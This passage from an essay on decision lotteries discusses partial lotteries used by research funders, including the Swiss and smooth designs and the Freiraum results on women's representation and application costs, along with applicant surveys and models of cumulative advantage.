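A lender can reply that its existing rule is also untested on the people it refuses, and that it can explore without taking a loan away from anyone. Neither point helps borrowers who default on loans they would not otherwise have received, so it seems a lender should at least keep these loans small and limit how many people it exposes to this risk.

Even supporters of lotteries object to using them in criminal justice. Jain and colleagues argue that randomising judgments would be unfair because each defendant is entitled to a judgment on their own case and is not competing with other defendants for a scarce good. This argument counts against the weighted coin that Ensign and colleagues considered for parole. Jain and colleagues also reject disagreement among human decision-makers as a substitute for a designed lottery, because biased decision-makers do not spread their errors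 evenly. Randomly assigning cases to judges may produce useful data, but it does not give defendants chances that match their claims.

### How research funders draw lots

Research funders have made more use of lotteries than most institutions. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that review panels cannot reliably pick out the best proposals, and proposed that panels identify the good ones and choose among them by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand had begun something similar in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. The Austrian Science Fund announced its 1,000 Ideas programme at the end of that year, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*, and now also uses a partial lottery.

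In the simplest design, every proposal above a minimum standard has the same chance of funding, so an outstanding proposal can be rejected while an adequate one is funded. The Swiss fund instead estimates a range for each proposal, correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. It funds proposals whose range lies above the funding line, rejects those with a range below it, and draws lots among those whose range includes it.

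The Swiss lottery decides few applications. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the rule to 353 proposals from 2020, it accepted 28% outright and entered only 3.7% in the draw, about 13 proposals with a 54% chance each. Under this design, a larger budget can also lower a proposal's chance of funding. Some proposals had a 75% chance when there was enough money for 89 grants but only 52% when there was enough for 90, because the extra grant moved the funding line and brought more competitors into the draw. MERIT has the same defect, though its designers offer a modified version without it.

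Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) point out in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that a three-part design has two sharp cutoffs, although funders use lotteries partly to make small differences between scores matter less. Using reviews from two large machine learning conferences, they found that changing a single review by one point could shift a paper's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under both the Swiss rule and MERIT.

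Their alternative raises a candidate's chance of a grant in a straight line between two scores. Suppose four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 compete for two grants, and each candidate's chance is twice the score minus 0.6, limited to between 0 and 1. Their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, which add up to two grants. If the second candidate's score rises to 0.5, the rule subtracts 0.7 instead of 0.6 to keep the total at two. That candidate's chance rises to 30% and the third one's falls to 70%. A steeper line selects better candidates but makes each review matter more.

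When similarity is measured by score, the same rule also selects the best candidates that individual fairness allows. It does nothing to equalise acceptance rates between groups, and its designers have not yet studied how reviewers and applicants respond to it.

### More women among the winners

A draw with equal odds satisfies demographic parity on average among the people who enter it, but what happens before or after the draw can still favour one group.

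The Volkswagen Foundation reports results that fit this pattern. Before 2017, women submitted one in six of the approved proposals in one of its funding programmes. With a partial lottery, the share was one in four, in line with women's share of the applications.

The most detailed figures come from Freiraum, a German programme that funds new ideas for university teaching. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, compared three years of the programme. In 2022, the foundation that runs Freiraum accepted full proposals in order of arrival until it had 600. In 2023 and 2024, applicants first sent in a text of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew about 500 of these by lot, invited full proposals from the winners and had reviewers assess them.

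| Year | Who could submit a full proposal | Women among applicants | Women among those funded | People funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The first to apply | 40.8% | 38.0% | 234 |
| 2023 | Winners of the draw | 44.7% | 46.6% | 174 |
| 2024 | Winners of the draw | 45.1% | 47.4% | 152 |

The rise among funded applicants is uncertain. Luebber and colleagues reported p-values of 0.047 and 0.043 from one-sided tests, and neither difference would have been significant in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The draw cannot favour women, so it does not explain why their share of the grants exceeded their share of the applications. The excess must come from chance or from the later stages, which also changed. In 2022, one academic and one student reviewed each proposal, and two academics and one student did afterwards.

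The comparison year was also unusual. A race to apply first probably favours people with free time and support staff. Applicants also risk much less work on a short text than on a full proposal, so a funder might attract just as many women with short applications and no lottery.

The evidence for savings looks stronger. Applicants and their colleagues spent about 11 hours on a short text and 72 hours on a full proposal. The researchers estimate that the 2024 round cost €4.2 million in total, compared with €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. This comparison depends on what people said they would have done, and the hours for full proposals come from only about 80 respondents.

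### What applicants think of lotteries

In 2024, Luebber and colleagues also asked applicants whether they preferred this lottery or conventional review of full proposals. Both options had the same overall success rate of about 4%. The lottery was preferred by 49.6% of applicants and conventional review by 47.8%. Reviewers were split similarly.

Applicants seem to have accepted the lottery because it saved them effort, which is very different from Broome's reasons. While 84% favoured it for the amount of work involved, only 25% favoured it for the quality of the winning projects and 35% for fairness, and most of those who expressed a view on fairness thought it less fair. Only a third thought the lottery gave them a better personal chance, although the average chance was the same, so many presumably considered their own proposal better than average.

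Only about 16% of applicants answered the survey, and all of them had already chosen to enter a programme with a lottery. Teaching grants are rare in Germany, so applicants may also have had few alternatives. Other surveys have found majority support for partial lotteries among scientists, but scientists know from experience how erratic peer review can be. People who lose a draw for a mortgage or a school place may not be as accepting.

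### Chance over many generations

A small random difference between groups can also last. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two groups that start out identical and compete for college places in every generation. The college prefers better-qualified people and admits equally qualified people from both groups at the same rate. Attending college makes a person, and therefore the next generation, more likely to be well qualified. The selection rule is deterministic, and the only randomness is in what happens to people afterwards.

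Gaps between the groups still appear, eventually close, and then open again. They are larger in small populations and last longer when college matters more. If members of the leading group also get even a slight advantage, for example through better contacts, a gap that began by chance can become permanent.

This complicates the expectation of Jain and colleagues that lotteries will weaken such cumulative advantage because the places no longer keep going to the same people. A lottery also adds random variation in every round, unless the college draws a fixed number of people from each group, which requires using group membership in the draw. Pokharel and colleagues did not model random selection, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.
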